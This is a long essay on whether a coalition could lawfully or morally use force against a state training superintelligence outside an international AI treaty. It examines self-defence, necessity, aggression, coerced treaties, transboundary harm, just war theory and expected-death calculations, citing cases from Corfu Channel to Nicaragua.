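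Necessity would also be hard to show. Ten weeks is enough time to make H an offer, cut off its foreign suppliers and go to the Security Council, which acted within days over Kuwait in 1990. A run that only reached the MIRI draft's limit would leave no time for these steps. But dozens of existing models have passed that limit without disaster, so such a run would be a poor reason for an attack.

Proportionality is the easiest condition to meet. A night raid on the data centre might be proportionate if nothing milder could stop the run. If cutting its power line would be enough to stop it, destroying the building would be excessive, and so would trying to overthrow H's government.

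The coalition's best argument is that a danger counts as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass, even if the harm itself is further off. A strike before the run ends could prevent the model from being created, but a strike after H has copied it would be too late. A rule that made the coalition wait for an attack would then protect nobody. Schmitt calls it absurd to require a state to "take the first hit", and a superintelligence that escaped human control might leave no survivors to respond. The High-level Panel assumed that there would still be time for other methods if the Council refused, which is false if the danger becomes irreversible in ten weeks.

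The most damaging reply, in Opinio Juris, is that the last-window test has no clear limits once an attack no longer has to be close in time. Opinio Juris compares two of Schmitt's articles. In 2022, writing about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he required an enemy to have the capability to attack. In 2025 he accepted a likelihood that Iran would soon acquire that capability, which leaves unclear how soon and how likely that must be. A state with weak bombs could also claim an earlier window than one with strong bombs, because it would lose its chance to strike as soon as its enemy dug a bunker those bombs couldn't destroy.

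With AI, some state could always claim that its window to act is closing. The coalition could say that its last good chance came before H started training, before it installed the chips, or before it bought them. Other states could use the same test against the coalition's members. American and Chinese companies have much larger clusters than H, and a government that expected them to build superintelligence could claim a right to bomb those clusters while it still had the chance. If H expected a strike, it could claim a right to hit the coalition's airfields first.

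The test also assumes that someone has decided to attack, which is not the case if the fear is that H's engineers will lose control of their system. Corn and Jensen considered a much stronger rival, China, and still concluded that its development of AI was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. The last-chance argument is a serious reason to change the law, but it does not describe current law.

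An unlawful strike on State H would give it the right to defend itself, and its allies could lawfully join in. As Khachatryan says of Iran, there is no right of self-defence against an act of self-defence. H could lawfully hit the forces that had attacked it, but it could not, as Iran did, bomb neighbours that had taken no part.

The coalition would not have a much better case for force if H had joined the treaty and then broken it. When a state breaks a promise, the other parties may suspend agreements or take countermeasures, but they may not use force. Khachatryan makes this point about the American bombing of Iran in July 2026, which followed a breach of a ceasefire. Force used in response to a completed breach is an armed reprisal, which is illegal.

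### The survival of a state

The International Court's 1996 opinion found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But the judges said they could not decide whether it would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". A coalition's lawyers would certainly quote that sentence. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided it.

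The judges suggested that the law might permit even nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake, but they were discussing which weapons a state may use once it is already entitled to defend itself. They did not say that a threat to survival creates that entitlement without an armed attack, so their reasoning does not show that an air raid would be lawful, even when every state's survival is at stake.

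Shany and Cohen connect the passage with a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which states used to justify preventive strikes and interventions in neighbouring countries. Most lawyers think the Charter replaced this right. Shany and Cohen suggest it may be returning because the Council so often fails to act, though they regard this as highly problematic. Their critics in Just Security answer that its return would mostly benefit the few governments able to fight far from home. Countries such as Ukraine, which face real threats to their existence, depend on other states upholding the ban on force.

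### The plea of necessity

A separate doctrine, also called necessity, excuses a state that breaks an international obligation in order to avert a disaster. It is unrelated to self-defence, so it does not require an attack. Under the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, a state may plead it only if the state had no other way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and if the breach did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A state that helped to cause the peril cannot use the plea.

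The Commission's best-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967. When salvage failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and nobody protested.

In a 1997 ruling on a dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a peril could be imminent even if it lay far in the future, as long as it was certain and inevitable. Hungary lost because the environmental damage it feared was too uncertain. A coalition would face the same objection while AI researchers disagree so widely about the chance of catastrophe.

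Necessity would not excuse an attack on State H, even if catastrophe were certain. Under Article 26 of the 2001 articles, necessity cannot justify breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. The ban on aggression is the standard example. Some lawyers argue that a very small use of force might fall outside this bar, but destroying State H's largest data centre would be unlikely to qualify. Belgium pleaded necessity for the Kosovo bombing before the International Court in 1999, but the Court never ruled on the plea.

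The plea may be more useful for milder measures. It might excuse a coalition that corrupted H's training data or suspended a trade treaty with H, if the evidence of danger were strong enough. But H could reply that the coalition's companies had sold it the chips and so helped cause the peril.

### Treaties signed under attack

Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty obtained by unlawful force is void, so the coalition would gain little by bombing State H until it signed. A few years of compliance alone would not make the treaty valid, and H's next government could restart the programme and claim that H had never been bound.

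At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, a group of developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments feared that this would put too many treaties in doubt. The conference instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration, which does not void treaties obtained through it.

A state that claims duress has to prove it. In 1973 Iceland said that it had made a fishing agreement with Britain in 1961 while the Royal Navy was patrolling its waters. The International Court accepted that an agreement made under duress is void, but dismissed Iceland's claim because it was vague and had no evidence behind it. If State H's data centre had been bombed, State H could use the destruction as evidence.

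Khachatryan raises the same doubt about the 2026 agreements between the United States and Iran, because both sides kept using force while they negotiated. He also criticises the American blockade of Iranian ports, which Washington kept in place partly as something to trade away. States may use force in self-defence to halt an attack, but not to improve their bargaining position. This is a serious problem for any coalition that wants to force H to sign or surrender its chips, because it would be using force to bargain.

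A Security Council mandate would solve most of the legal problem with forcing a holdout state to sign a treaty. A treaty signed under pressure that the Council had authorised could be valid, and the Council could also impose the limits directly. In June 1999 Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo after 11 weeks of NATO bombing that the Council had not authorised. The next day the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which required the withdrawal under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so Yugoslavia's duty to leave no longer depended on an agreement it had signed under attack.

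## Whether unregulated development can count as aggression

A coalition may not use force in self-defence until an attack has begun or, as many lawyers think, is about to begin. It wouldn't have to wait if State H's training run were itself an attack. The argument for treating it as one is that an attack is wrong because it exposes people to death without their consent and leaves them no safe way to avoid it. A state that trains a system which may kill everyone does this to every person on Earth. It makes no difference to the victims whether software or missiles kill them, or whether H meant well. On this view, H attacks everyone by building the system, and everyone may use force to stop it.

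If H's unregulated development counts as aggression, H has no right to shoot down the coalition's bombers, its allies may not lawfully help it, and nobody owes it anything for the wrecked data centre. Otherwise, the coalition may have started a war.

In law, aggression is a state's use of armed force against another state in violation of the UN Charter. In ethics, it is the wrong that gives its victim a just cause for war. A holdout state's unregulated development could therefore be aggression in the ethical sense even if it is not in the legal sense.

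### Versions of the claim

The middle-powers proposal comes closest to the full claim that unregulated development is aggression, because it calls the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat tantamount to an armed attack. This conflates a sign that an attack is coming with an attack itself. The members would in effect agree to treat research as if it were an attack.

Scher and colleagues make a weaker claim. Article XII of their draft calls the development of superintelligence anywhere a threat to all parties, and adds that the parties will not regard force against it as aggression. It never calls the developer an aggressor, since a state can endanger others without attacking them.

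The draft also imposes no duty to respond to H, though one would expect such a duty if H were attacking everybody. According to MIRI's summary, Article I does not oblige signatories to enforce the ban on outsiders, only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against them. Article X encourages parties to help detect dangerous work in non-party countries but doesn't require it. NATO members, by contrast, have agreed to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and each must do something to help.

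The treaty on the book's website uses stronger language. Its *Preamble* expresses alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people", and a note to *Article I* describes a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". A comparable danger doesn't establish that the builder has done the same wrong as a government that launches missiles, since building a superintelligence is more like building a nuclear arsenal that might launch on its own.

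Scher and colleagues discuss individual guilt only in a footnote, where they suggest that parties might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". That wording would make it hard to convict an engineer who sincerely believed the system was safe.

### Aggression in law

The UN General Assembly adopted its *Definition of Aggression* (Resolution 3314) without a vote in 1974. Article 1 defines aggression as "the use of armed force by a State" against another state's sovereignty, territory or independence, or in any other way that breaks the UN Charter. Article 3 lists seven examples, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and sending armed bands across a border. All seven involve armed forces or weapons, and none covers developing a dangerous technology at home.

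The coalition's lawyers would probably point to Article 4, which says that the list is not exhaustive and that the Security Council may find other acts to be aggression. The Council could in principle find that H's training run is aggression, but it would gain little by doing so, because it can already authorise force against a mere threat to the peace, and any permanent member could veto either decision. According to a United Nations background note, the Council has rarely if ever used the definition as guidance.

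The definition fits the coalition's behaviour much better than H's. If the coalition bombed H's data centre without a legal right to, it would be the first to use armed force in breach of the Charter, which Article 2 treats as initial evidence of aggression. The Council could still decide that the raid was too minor to count. Under Article 5, no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression, so the coalition's good purpose would not excuse an unlawful raid.

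Aggression is also a crime under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. The ICC Review Conference's *The crime of aggression* (2010) reused the Assembly's wording and added two restrictions. The violation of the Charter must be "manifest" in its character, gravity and scale, and only people able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime, which excludes ordinary engineers.

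The crime of aggression includes "planning" and "preparation", but the prosecutor also has to prove that the state went on to use armed force. A president who prepares an invasion and then cancels it has not committed the crime. Assembling chips would therefore not be enough even if H's leaders were preparing an invasion, which they may not be.

Leaders who ordered a strike on H would be more exposed to prosecution. Crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression* notes that lawful self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council fall outside the crime. A sincere belief that the strike was legal would not be enough, because the prosecutor has to show only that the leader knew the facts that made the strike a manifest violation. American and Chinese leaders would face little risk in practice, because neither country has joined the Rome Statute and the Court cannot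 try a non-member's nationals for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case.

### Nicaragua's army

In the 1980s the United States armed rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government and mined its harbours. American officials complained that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved that it had aggressive intentions. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice called that complaint irrelevant. It held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to every state.

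Washington formally argued that it was protecting El Salvador, where it accused Nicaragua of arming rebels. The Court held that supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack, although it may be unlawful in other ways. Installing AI chips in a data centre is further from violence than arming people who are already fighting, so it is very unlikely to count as an armed attack.

In Nicaragua, the Court also rejected a defence based on human rights, because mining ports and destroying oil installations did not fit a strictly humanitarian aim. A coalition could answer that destroying H's chips would directly serve its aim of preventing a catastrophe. It could also argue that the ruling on armaments doesn't suit AI. A tank harms nobody until someone decides to use it, and a neighbour can deter that decision, but if H lost control of a superintelligence, nobody in H would be deciding whether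 it caused harm. This argument is a fair reason to want a new rule, but even if a court accepted it, the coalition would still have to show that an armed attack had taken place.

The coalition's members cannot create the rule for H by agreeing to it among themselves, because H has not consented. Trying to might also endanger their treaty. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts, when the parties conclude it, with a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression. Article 44 prevents the parties from deleting the offending clause and keeping the rest. If Article XII of the MIRI draft authorised aggression, the inspections and the limits on training could therefore be void too. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the article to allow only lawful self-defence, but the article would then add nothing to the rights the coalition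 already had.

### Harm that crosses borders

International law restricts states that endanger their neighbours without attacking them. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal awarded compensation and, in 1941, ordered controls on the smelter. It held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, when clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

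The UN's International Law Commission published a fuller version of the duty in 2001. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. It must assess a risky project in advance, warn the countries it might affect and consult them. The Commission included activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. That describes the fear about superintelligence much better than any definition of aggression. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences", so H might dispute that they apply to software. But the International Court of Justice has treated the basic duty as customary law, most recently in its 2025 opinion on climate change.

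This duty gives the coalition a more practical argument than the charge of aggression. Experts disagree about whether H's model would be dangerous, but the coalition can much more easily show that H refused to discuss the danger or never assessed it. A state that breaches the duty must stop doing so and repair any damage. Injured states may respond with countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, but not with force.

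In a dispute between Britain and Albania, the International Court of Justice strictly separated a state's responsibility for a danger from another state's right to act against it on that state's territory. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible for the deaths because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. But it also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing them. The Court rejected Britain's plea of self-help even though the mines had killed British sailors and the danger still existed.

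Governments have responded to dangerous weapons tests in a similar way. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, one of the crew later died, and the United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability. When France kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific, Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, which in 1973 ordered France to avoid tests that spread fallout onto their territory. France ignored the order and kept testing for two more summers. New Zealand sent a frigate to protest, but no government claimed a right to bomb the test site.

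The law does not permit war over a breach of this duty, partly because almost every state endangers its neighbours somehow, through dams, chemical plants or nuclear reactors. If each breach justified an attack, some government would nearly always have a legal excuse for one. The duty is also one of care, so a state may breach it without hurting anybody. But compensation is useless if the harm kills everyone entitled to it. Before the run finished, a coalition would therefore need a Security Council decision or, if H had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, an urgent court order. France's behaviour suggests that the order alone might not be enough.

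### Endangering people and attacking them

The ethical claim doesn't depend on these definitions, but it has its own difficulties. Imposing a risk on people isn't enough to make someone an attacker. A careful driver imposes a tiny risk of death on every pedestrian she passes, and nobody thinks she is attacking them.

Imposing a large enough risk on others may count as aggression. If a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, the stranger has about a 17 per cent chance of dying. The stranger may surely fight back. He could also fight back if the gun had 20 chambers and the risk were 5 per cent, which is one of the median estimates that AI researchers gave for an existential catastrophe from AI. The gunman's sincere hope that nobody will die makes little difference, because he has no right to gamble with someone else's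 life.

But H's leaders may sincerely believe that the technology isn't dangerous, and some respectable researchers agree. Others reject limits for reasons of national power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), an American policy scholar and a physicist, call AI arms control a disastrous mistake in the title of their article. They stress how much AI could increase a state's power. A government that accepts this view may think it is protecting its citizens by refusing to sign.

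H may also expect benefits that the gunman could not, such as new medicines. We accept the driver's risk partly because roads are useful to nearly everyone and most people impose similar risks on each other. That reasoning applies poorly to an AI project that might kill everyone. Other countries may share in its benefits, but they never agreed to the risk, and nobody could compensate them afterwards.

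States could also apply the label of aggression well beyond AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which could be launched on a false alarm, so a country without any might say that all nine were attacking it. A laboratory that makes influenza more contagious endangers people everywhere. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that led the campaign for the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, could call every large polluter an aggressor. The Court instead said that states which break their climate duties must stop and repair any damage they have caused.

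Supporters of the claim could limit it to dangers that threaten all of humanity, cannot be reversed and leave no defence once they begin. This would exclude coal-fired power stations but perhaps not large nuclear arsenals, since smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could ruin harvests and starve billions. The United States and China, the proposed founders of the MIRI coalition, would have trouble defending a definition that covered H's data centre but not their own missiles.

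The United States and China would also have helped create the danger they wanted to stop. American and Chinese companies had already trained models above the draft's limit, and H's chips probably came from an American designer. If exceeding the limit is an attack on humanity, these companies committed one before H did. Their governments may still stop H, just as someone who has left campfires burning may put out another person's. But they should bear more of the burden of stopping H, for instance by giving up their own largest models or offering a generous price for H's chips before they consider bombing them.

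### Engineers and citizens

Even if H's leaders have done something as bad as an attack, the coalition may not be entitled to kill other people in H. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people become liable to defensive force only if they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat. A minister who reads the warnings and orders the run anyway is responsible. The data centre's night guard is hardly responsible, and a patient in a hospital that uses the same computers isn't responsible at all.

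Engineers are the hard case. McMahan imagines a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car veers out of control towards a pedestrian. He thinks she is liable to defensive force, though not at fault, because she chose to drive knowing that cars can kill. An engineer who honestly believes that H's system is safe has also chosen risky work, so by McMahan's reasoning he may be liable even though he is not to blame.

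In 2010 another philosopher, Seth Lazar, objected that McMahan's view is unstable. If slight responsibility is enough to make people liable, many civilians who pay taxes or supply equipment are liable too, but if serious responsibility is required, many soldiers are not liable. The same problem would arise with an AI project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. A standard that covered only those critical staff would leave nearly everyone in H's data centre immune, along with practically all of H's citizens.

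The law of armed conflict also protects H's people by forbidding attacks on civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and on buildings unless they contribute effectively to military action. A data centre that trains a model for hospitals would not normally be a lawful target. If governments accepted that training a model was an armed attack, they could treat programmers as fighters and their offices as military targets. Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 makes this a realistic worry.

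### People who endanger others innocently

The best reply to the objection about good intentions comes from cases in which someone innocently endangers another person. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined that you are trapped at the bottom of a well and someone throws an innocent man down it. If he lands on you, he will survive but you will die. You have a ray gun that can destroy him as he falls. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that you may use it, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Michael Otsuka disagreed in 1994, arguing that the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander, and that you may not kill a bystander to save yourself.

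If Thomson is right, H's innocence does not by itself make it wrong for the coalition to use force. But the example doesn't show that H is an aggressor, because the falling man has done nothing wrong. It suggests that the coalition could stop calling H an aggressor and still have a moral case for force. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane make such a case for using force against harm that is neither happening nor imminent. They start from everyone's basic rights, and allow such force only within an institution whose rules protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attacks.

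If a coalition dropped the accusation of aggression, it would have to pay for the damage its attack caused. In a 1910 case in Minnesota, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves repeatedly drove it against the dock. The court thought the crew had acted reasonably but made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage. By the same reasoning, a coalition that destroyed an innocent state's data centre would owe it about $1.6 billion for the chips, plus the cost of the building and compensation for any deaths.

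### Three versions of State H

The claim is most convincing if H intends to dominate others. Suppose the coalition obtains H's approved plan to use the finished system to disable its neighbours' armed forces. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allowed a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intended to injure it, was actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the threatened state waited. H could meet all three conditions. Legally, H would still only be preparing, but using the project to intimidate its neighbours would break the Charter's ban on threats of force.

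The coalition would need H's plan itself, or evidence nearly as strong, because a large data centre is weak evidence of hostile intentions, just as Nicaragua's army was. The plan might also be unrealistic. Delaney points out that a nuclear-armed state can isolate its command systems from outside networks, which makes them hard to disable by cyberattack. A neighbour without nuclear weapons would have more to fear.

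Suppose H is reckless but does not intend to attack anyone. Its leaders accept that the run has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they skip the safety tests because a rival is close behind. They have broken the legal duty to prevent cross-border harm. They also morally resemble the man with the revolver, and the people they endanger have a strong complaint against them. "Reckless endangerment" would still describe this better than "aggression", and the difference affects how much force a coalition may use. A coalition might reasonably want to disarm a state that planned conquest, but a reckless state stops being a danger once it stops the run, so the coalition would have no reason to attack its army.

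The claim is weakest if H has a credible safety case, meaning a documented, evidence-based argument that its system is acceptably safe. The United States had something similar before the first atomic test in July 1945, when calculations persuaded physicists that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If any possibility of killing everyone counts as an attack, the test was an attack on the world unless the physicists could be completely certain. Supporters of the claim therefore have to say how large a risk must be to count as an attack.

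Safety cases can also be wrong, as the calculation at Bikini was. Suppose H estimates the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its analysis contains a serious mistake and the risk is really 10 per cent. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the risk H claims, but a hundredth of the risk that the reckless version of H accepts.

*Article II* of the treaty on the book's website would treat all three states alike if they trained above its limits without permission, because it presumes that any such run is an attempt to build superintelligence. The careful state might be in the most danger, because publishing its safety case would give the coalition proof of the forbidden run. If the coalition wants holdouts to publish safety cases, it will have to let independent experts review them before anyone uses them to justify an attack.

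## Whether preventive force can be right when extinction is at stake

A coalition could admit that State H has attacked nobody and that bombing its data centre would be illegal, and still believe the bombing would be right. Philosophers usually judge such beliefs by just war theory, a tradition of moral argument that goes back to medieval theologians such as Thomas Aquinas. Most writers in the tradition reject preventive war. A few allow an exception for extreme dangers, and anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody will want to invoke that exception.

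### Five tests for starting a war

Under just war theory, a government must pass several tests before it starts a war. It needs a just cause, which nearly always means defending itself or someone else against a wrongful attack. War must be a last resort, so the government must first try every peaceful measure with a reasonable chance of working. The harm it expects to cause must be proportionate to the harm it expects to prevent. It needs a reasonable prospect of success, because nobody should die for a hopeless plan. The decision must also come from a legitimate authority, which used to mean a sovereign ruler and for many writers now means the UN Security Council. In *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, Lango asks whether the UN itself could pass such tests if it used force preventively, and notes that writers disagree about what the tests require.

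A preventive war is hard to justify under several of these tests. The enemy has not attacked, diplomats may have years left to negotiate, and the harm from a war is hard to weigh against the harm from an attack that may never come.

European governments in the eighteenth century often fought to stop a neighbour from becoming too strong. Michael Walzer rejected such wars in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He thought a neighbour did no wrong by growing stronger, and that governments which fought over every shift in power would never stop fighting. According to *Preemption* (2010), a book review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, writers kept even the exception for imminent attacks very narrow because they feared governments would stretch it.

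### Why it matters whether an attack has begun

Jeff McMahan is one of Walzer's main critics, but he is nearly as cautious about preventive war. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, he first questions whether an attack that has already started is special. Nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered, so in a sense all defence is prevention. An attack in progress is mainly very good evidence that more harm is coming, and sometimes equally good evidence is available a week before the attack starts.

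McMahan imagines that you have an illness that will soon paralyse you for a while. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you when you can't move, and you find a detailed plan in his diary. The police think you are deluded, and only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy now if that is the only way to survive. The law normally forbids such killings because the police can protect you and because your enemy may change his mind, but here the police have failed to protect you.

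Many people, he suggests, would accept a preventive war on similar terms if there is compelling evidence of a future unjust attack, if waiting would make defence impossible or far more damaging, and if peaceful measures have failed or would fail. State H's training run could meet the second condition, since nobody could recall the model once H had copied it. The first condition would be much harder to meet, because H has not written down a plan to kill anyone, and its engineers may sincerely expect the model to cure diseases.

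### Bostrom's exception

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives a nanotechnology example that leaves almost no doubt about the danger. In it, a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble objects atom by atom. Designs for destructive replicators may already be on the internet, defences are much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have the same machine. Bostrom concludes that someone will sooner or later destroy the biosphere unless states control the technology.

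He hopes most governments would accept limits. He thinks the others should face pressure to join, then force or the threat of force if persuasion fails, because the need to save humanity overrides the usual duty to respect a country's sovereignty. He also calls the decision to go ahead without regulation an act of aggression, but that doesn't match the legal meaning of the term or describe every reckless state. In his view, an attack should be only as strong as needed to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, and it may be right to compensate citizens who had no part in their leaders' decision.

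Bostrom wanted people to discuss preventive force in advance, because democracies find it hard to act without public support, and the public usually wants to see a danger before it supports a war. The first demonstration of an existential danger might itself cause extinction. This is his best reason for treating such dangers differently from ordinary threats, since governments normally learn from disasters that leave survivors.

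In the same paper, Bostrom also recommended developing superintelligence early, because he thought it could advise governments and speed up defences against nanotechnology. He warned about its dangers but said that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway. State H could quote him in defence of its own programme. A coalition that uses force against superintelligence should remember that a careful expert on existential danger once wanted it developed sooner.

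In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom (2019) discusses a state that refuses to police its own citizens after someone invents an easy way to start a pandemic that could kill billions. Even if the state has a respectable reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy, he compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and thinks other countries would have grounds for complaint. He warns that countries could have as little as hours or days to stop such a danger after noticing it, so institutions have to exist beforehand.

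Bostrom gives a reason to want stronger global governance, but no test for when a coalition may bomb a country that resists it. He says that a global authority able to impose its will on any nation could become a tyranny that nobody could escape, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh that danger.

Recent writers on AI are less reserved about preventive force. According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, if any cause could justify limited military action, or even war should the other country escalate, saving the human race "ought to qualify". Few people would disagree if they were certain the strike would save the human race. The question is harder when it probably wouldn't, because H's model was harmless or H could rebuild.

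### Supreme emergency

Defenders of an exception sometimes appeal to Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency, which he used to judge Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War. Deliberately killing civilians is normally forbidden even in a just war, but he thought Britain might have been permitted to do it in 1940 and 1941, when it faced defeat by the Nazis and had few other ways to hit back. In his view, the permission ended once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and defeat was unlikely. Most of the bombing came later, including the destruction of Dresden in February 1945.

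Walzer asked how a country may fight a war it is already in, and he did not say that an emergency lets it start one. He also required the danger to be close and horrifying. Human extinction is easily horrifying enough, but a training run that might produce something dangerous is not clearly a close danger.

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from a case closer to State H. In December 1939 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, wanted to stop Swedish iron ore from reaching Germany by laying mines in the waters of Norway, which was neutral and had attacked nobody. He told the cabinet that in a "supreme emergency" the letter of the law must not obstruct its defenders. Walzer thought Churchill had made the argument too early, since Britain was not yet close to defeat. The navy laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany, which had already planned its invasion, attacked Norway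 the next day.

Walzer thought that victims keep their rights even in an emergency, and that leaders who override those rights do something terrible and remain guilty of it. A coalition that relied on his idea would therefore owe the people of State H an admission of wrongdoing as well as money.

### Counting expected deaths

Another way to defend a strike is to compare the deaths it would prevent with the deaths it might cause. Suppose State H's programme has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and a strike would cut that chance by 30 per cent, to 0.7 per cent. The expected number of lives saved is

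8 billion × 1% × 30% = 24 million.

Suppose the strike also has a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 500 million people, perhaps because H has a nuclear-armed ally. The expected death toll is 10 million, so the strike appears to save 14 million lives on balance. But if the chance of extinction were 0.1 per cent, the strike would be expected to save only 2.4 million lives, fewer than the 10 million expected deaths. Expected deaths and lives saved are equal when the chance of extinction is about 0.42 per cent.

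No one can measure the risk from a single programme precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 0.42 per cent. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent covers all future AI, and one mid-sized country's share of that risk could be very small.

The result is also sensitive to assumptions that have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is.

| Case (1% extinction risk unless stated) | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Balance |
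|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 24 million | 10 million | +14 million |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% | 2.4 million | 10 million | −7.6 million |
| 81% chance that the site holds a secret project | 19.4 million | 10 million | +9.4 million |
| 32% chance that it does | 7.7 million | 10 million | −2.3 million |
| 20% chance that the strike speeds up a secret programme | 11.2 million | 10 million | +1.2 million |
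| That 20% chance, and an 81% chance that the site is real | 9.1 million | 10 million | −0.9 million |
| A peaceful offer would already cut the risk by 20% | 8 million | 10 million | −2 million |

The 81 and 32 per cent figures come from the earlier example of false alarms: 81 per cent is the chance when two independent sources have flagged a site, and 32 per cent the chance when only one has. The coalition needs to be about 42 per cent sure that it has the right building, so a strike based on a single source is not worth it.

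A strike can also make the danger worse, as Israel's raid on Osirak may have done in Iraq. In the table, a state that responds with a hidden crash programme raises the chance of extinction from 1 to 1.5 per cent, which adds 40 million expected deaths. A 20 per cent chance of that response almost cancels the strike's benefit, and above 22 per cent the strike causes more expected deaths than it prevents. The strike still saves lives in expectation if we count only that 20 per cent risk or only the 19 per cent chance of hitting the wrong building, but not if we count both.

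The last row applies the test of last resort. If a coalition could buy H's chips, it should compare a strike with that offer, not just with doing nothing. If the offer would cut the risk by 20 per cent without endangering anyone, the strike would add only another 10 percentage points, and 8 million lives do not outweigh 10 million.

### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If the population stayed at 8 billion and each century brought a new set of people, 80 trillion people would live over the next million years. A strike that lowered the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.7 per cent would then save 240 billion expected lives, and subtracting the 10 million lost would barely change the total. If the risk were only 0.1 per cent and the strike cut it by the same proportion, it would still save 24 billion, so the lower risk no longer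 reverses the verdict.

But a nuclear war could also prevent those future generations from existing. If a strike had a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, and that war had a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction, the strike would add as much extinction risk as it removed. If the risk from H were only 0.1 per cent, this would be true even if the war had a 1.5 per cent chance of causing extinction. So once a government counts future people, its decision depends mostly on whether humanity would recover from a nuclear war, and researchers disagree about that too.

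Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one without an existential disaster. Suppose a nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. Even if H's programme has only a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the strike removes 0.03 percentage points of extinction risk and adds 0.02. Maxipok therefore favours the strike, although in expectation it kills more people alive today than it saves. Bostrom calls Maxipok only a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims, and this example shows why it needs that limit. Some philosophers also deny that we wrong people by failing to bring them into existence, and on their view the first calculation is closer to right.

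### One strike or a general rule

Richard Posner, an American judge, published a similar calculation in December 2004. He imagined an even chance of an attack that would cost its victim 100 units. The victim could spend 15 on defence and reduce its expected losses to 20, for a total of 35, or remove the danger now with a strike that cost 5. Posner concluded the strike was worth it. His son Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, both law professors, built a fuller model of force against "rogue" states in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), which argues that under certain conditions the law should let states use force before a threat is imminent.

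In *Consequentialism for beginners*, a reply to Richard Posner, the economist John Quiggin (2004) broadly agreed that consequences decide whether an act is right. But he asked whether governments should calculate the consequences of each war or of a general rule against starting one. A calculation for a single war leaves out what other governments will do once they are allowed to start wars on the same grounds.

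The American legal philosopher David Luban had made a fuller version of this argument earlier that year, in *Preventive War*. A general licence for preventive war would let a state attack any rival that might become dangerous. Most rivals meet that description, and each would also have to worry that the other was about to attack under the same licence. Wars would become frequent and routine. Luban defends the ban on striking first because it prevents wars, not because he thinks sovereignty is sacred.

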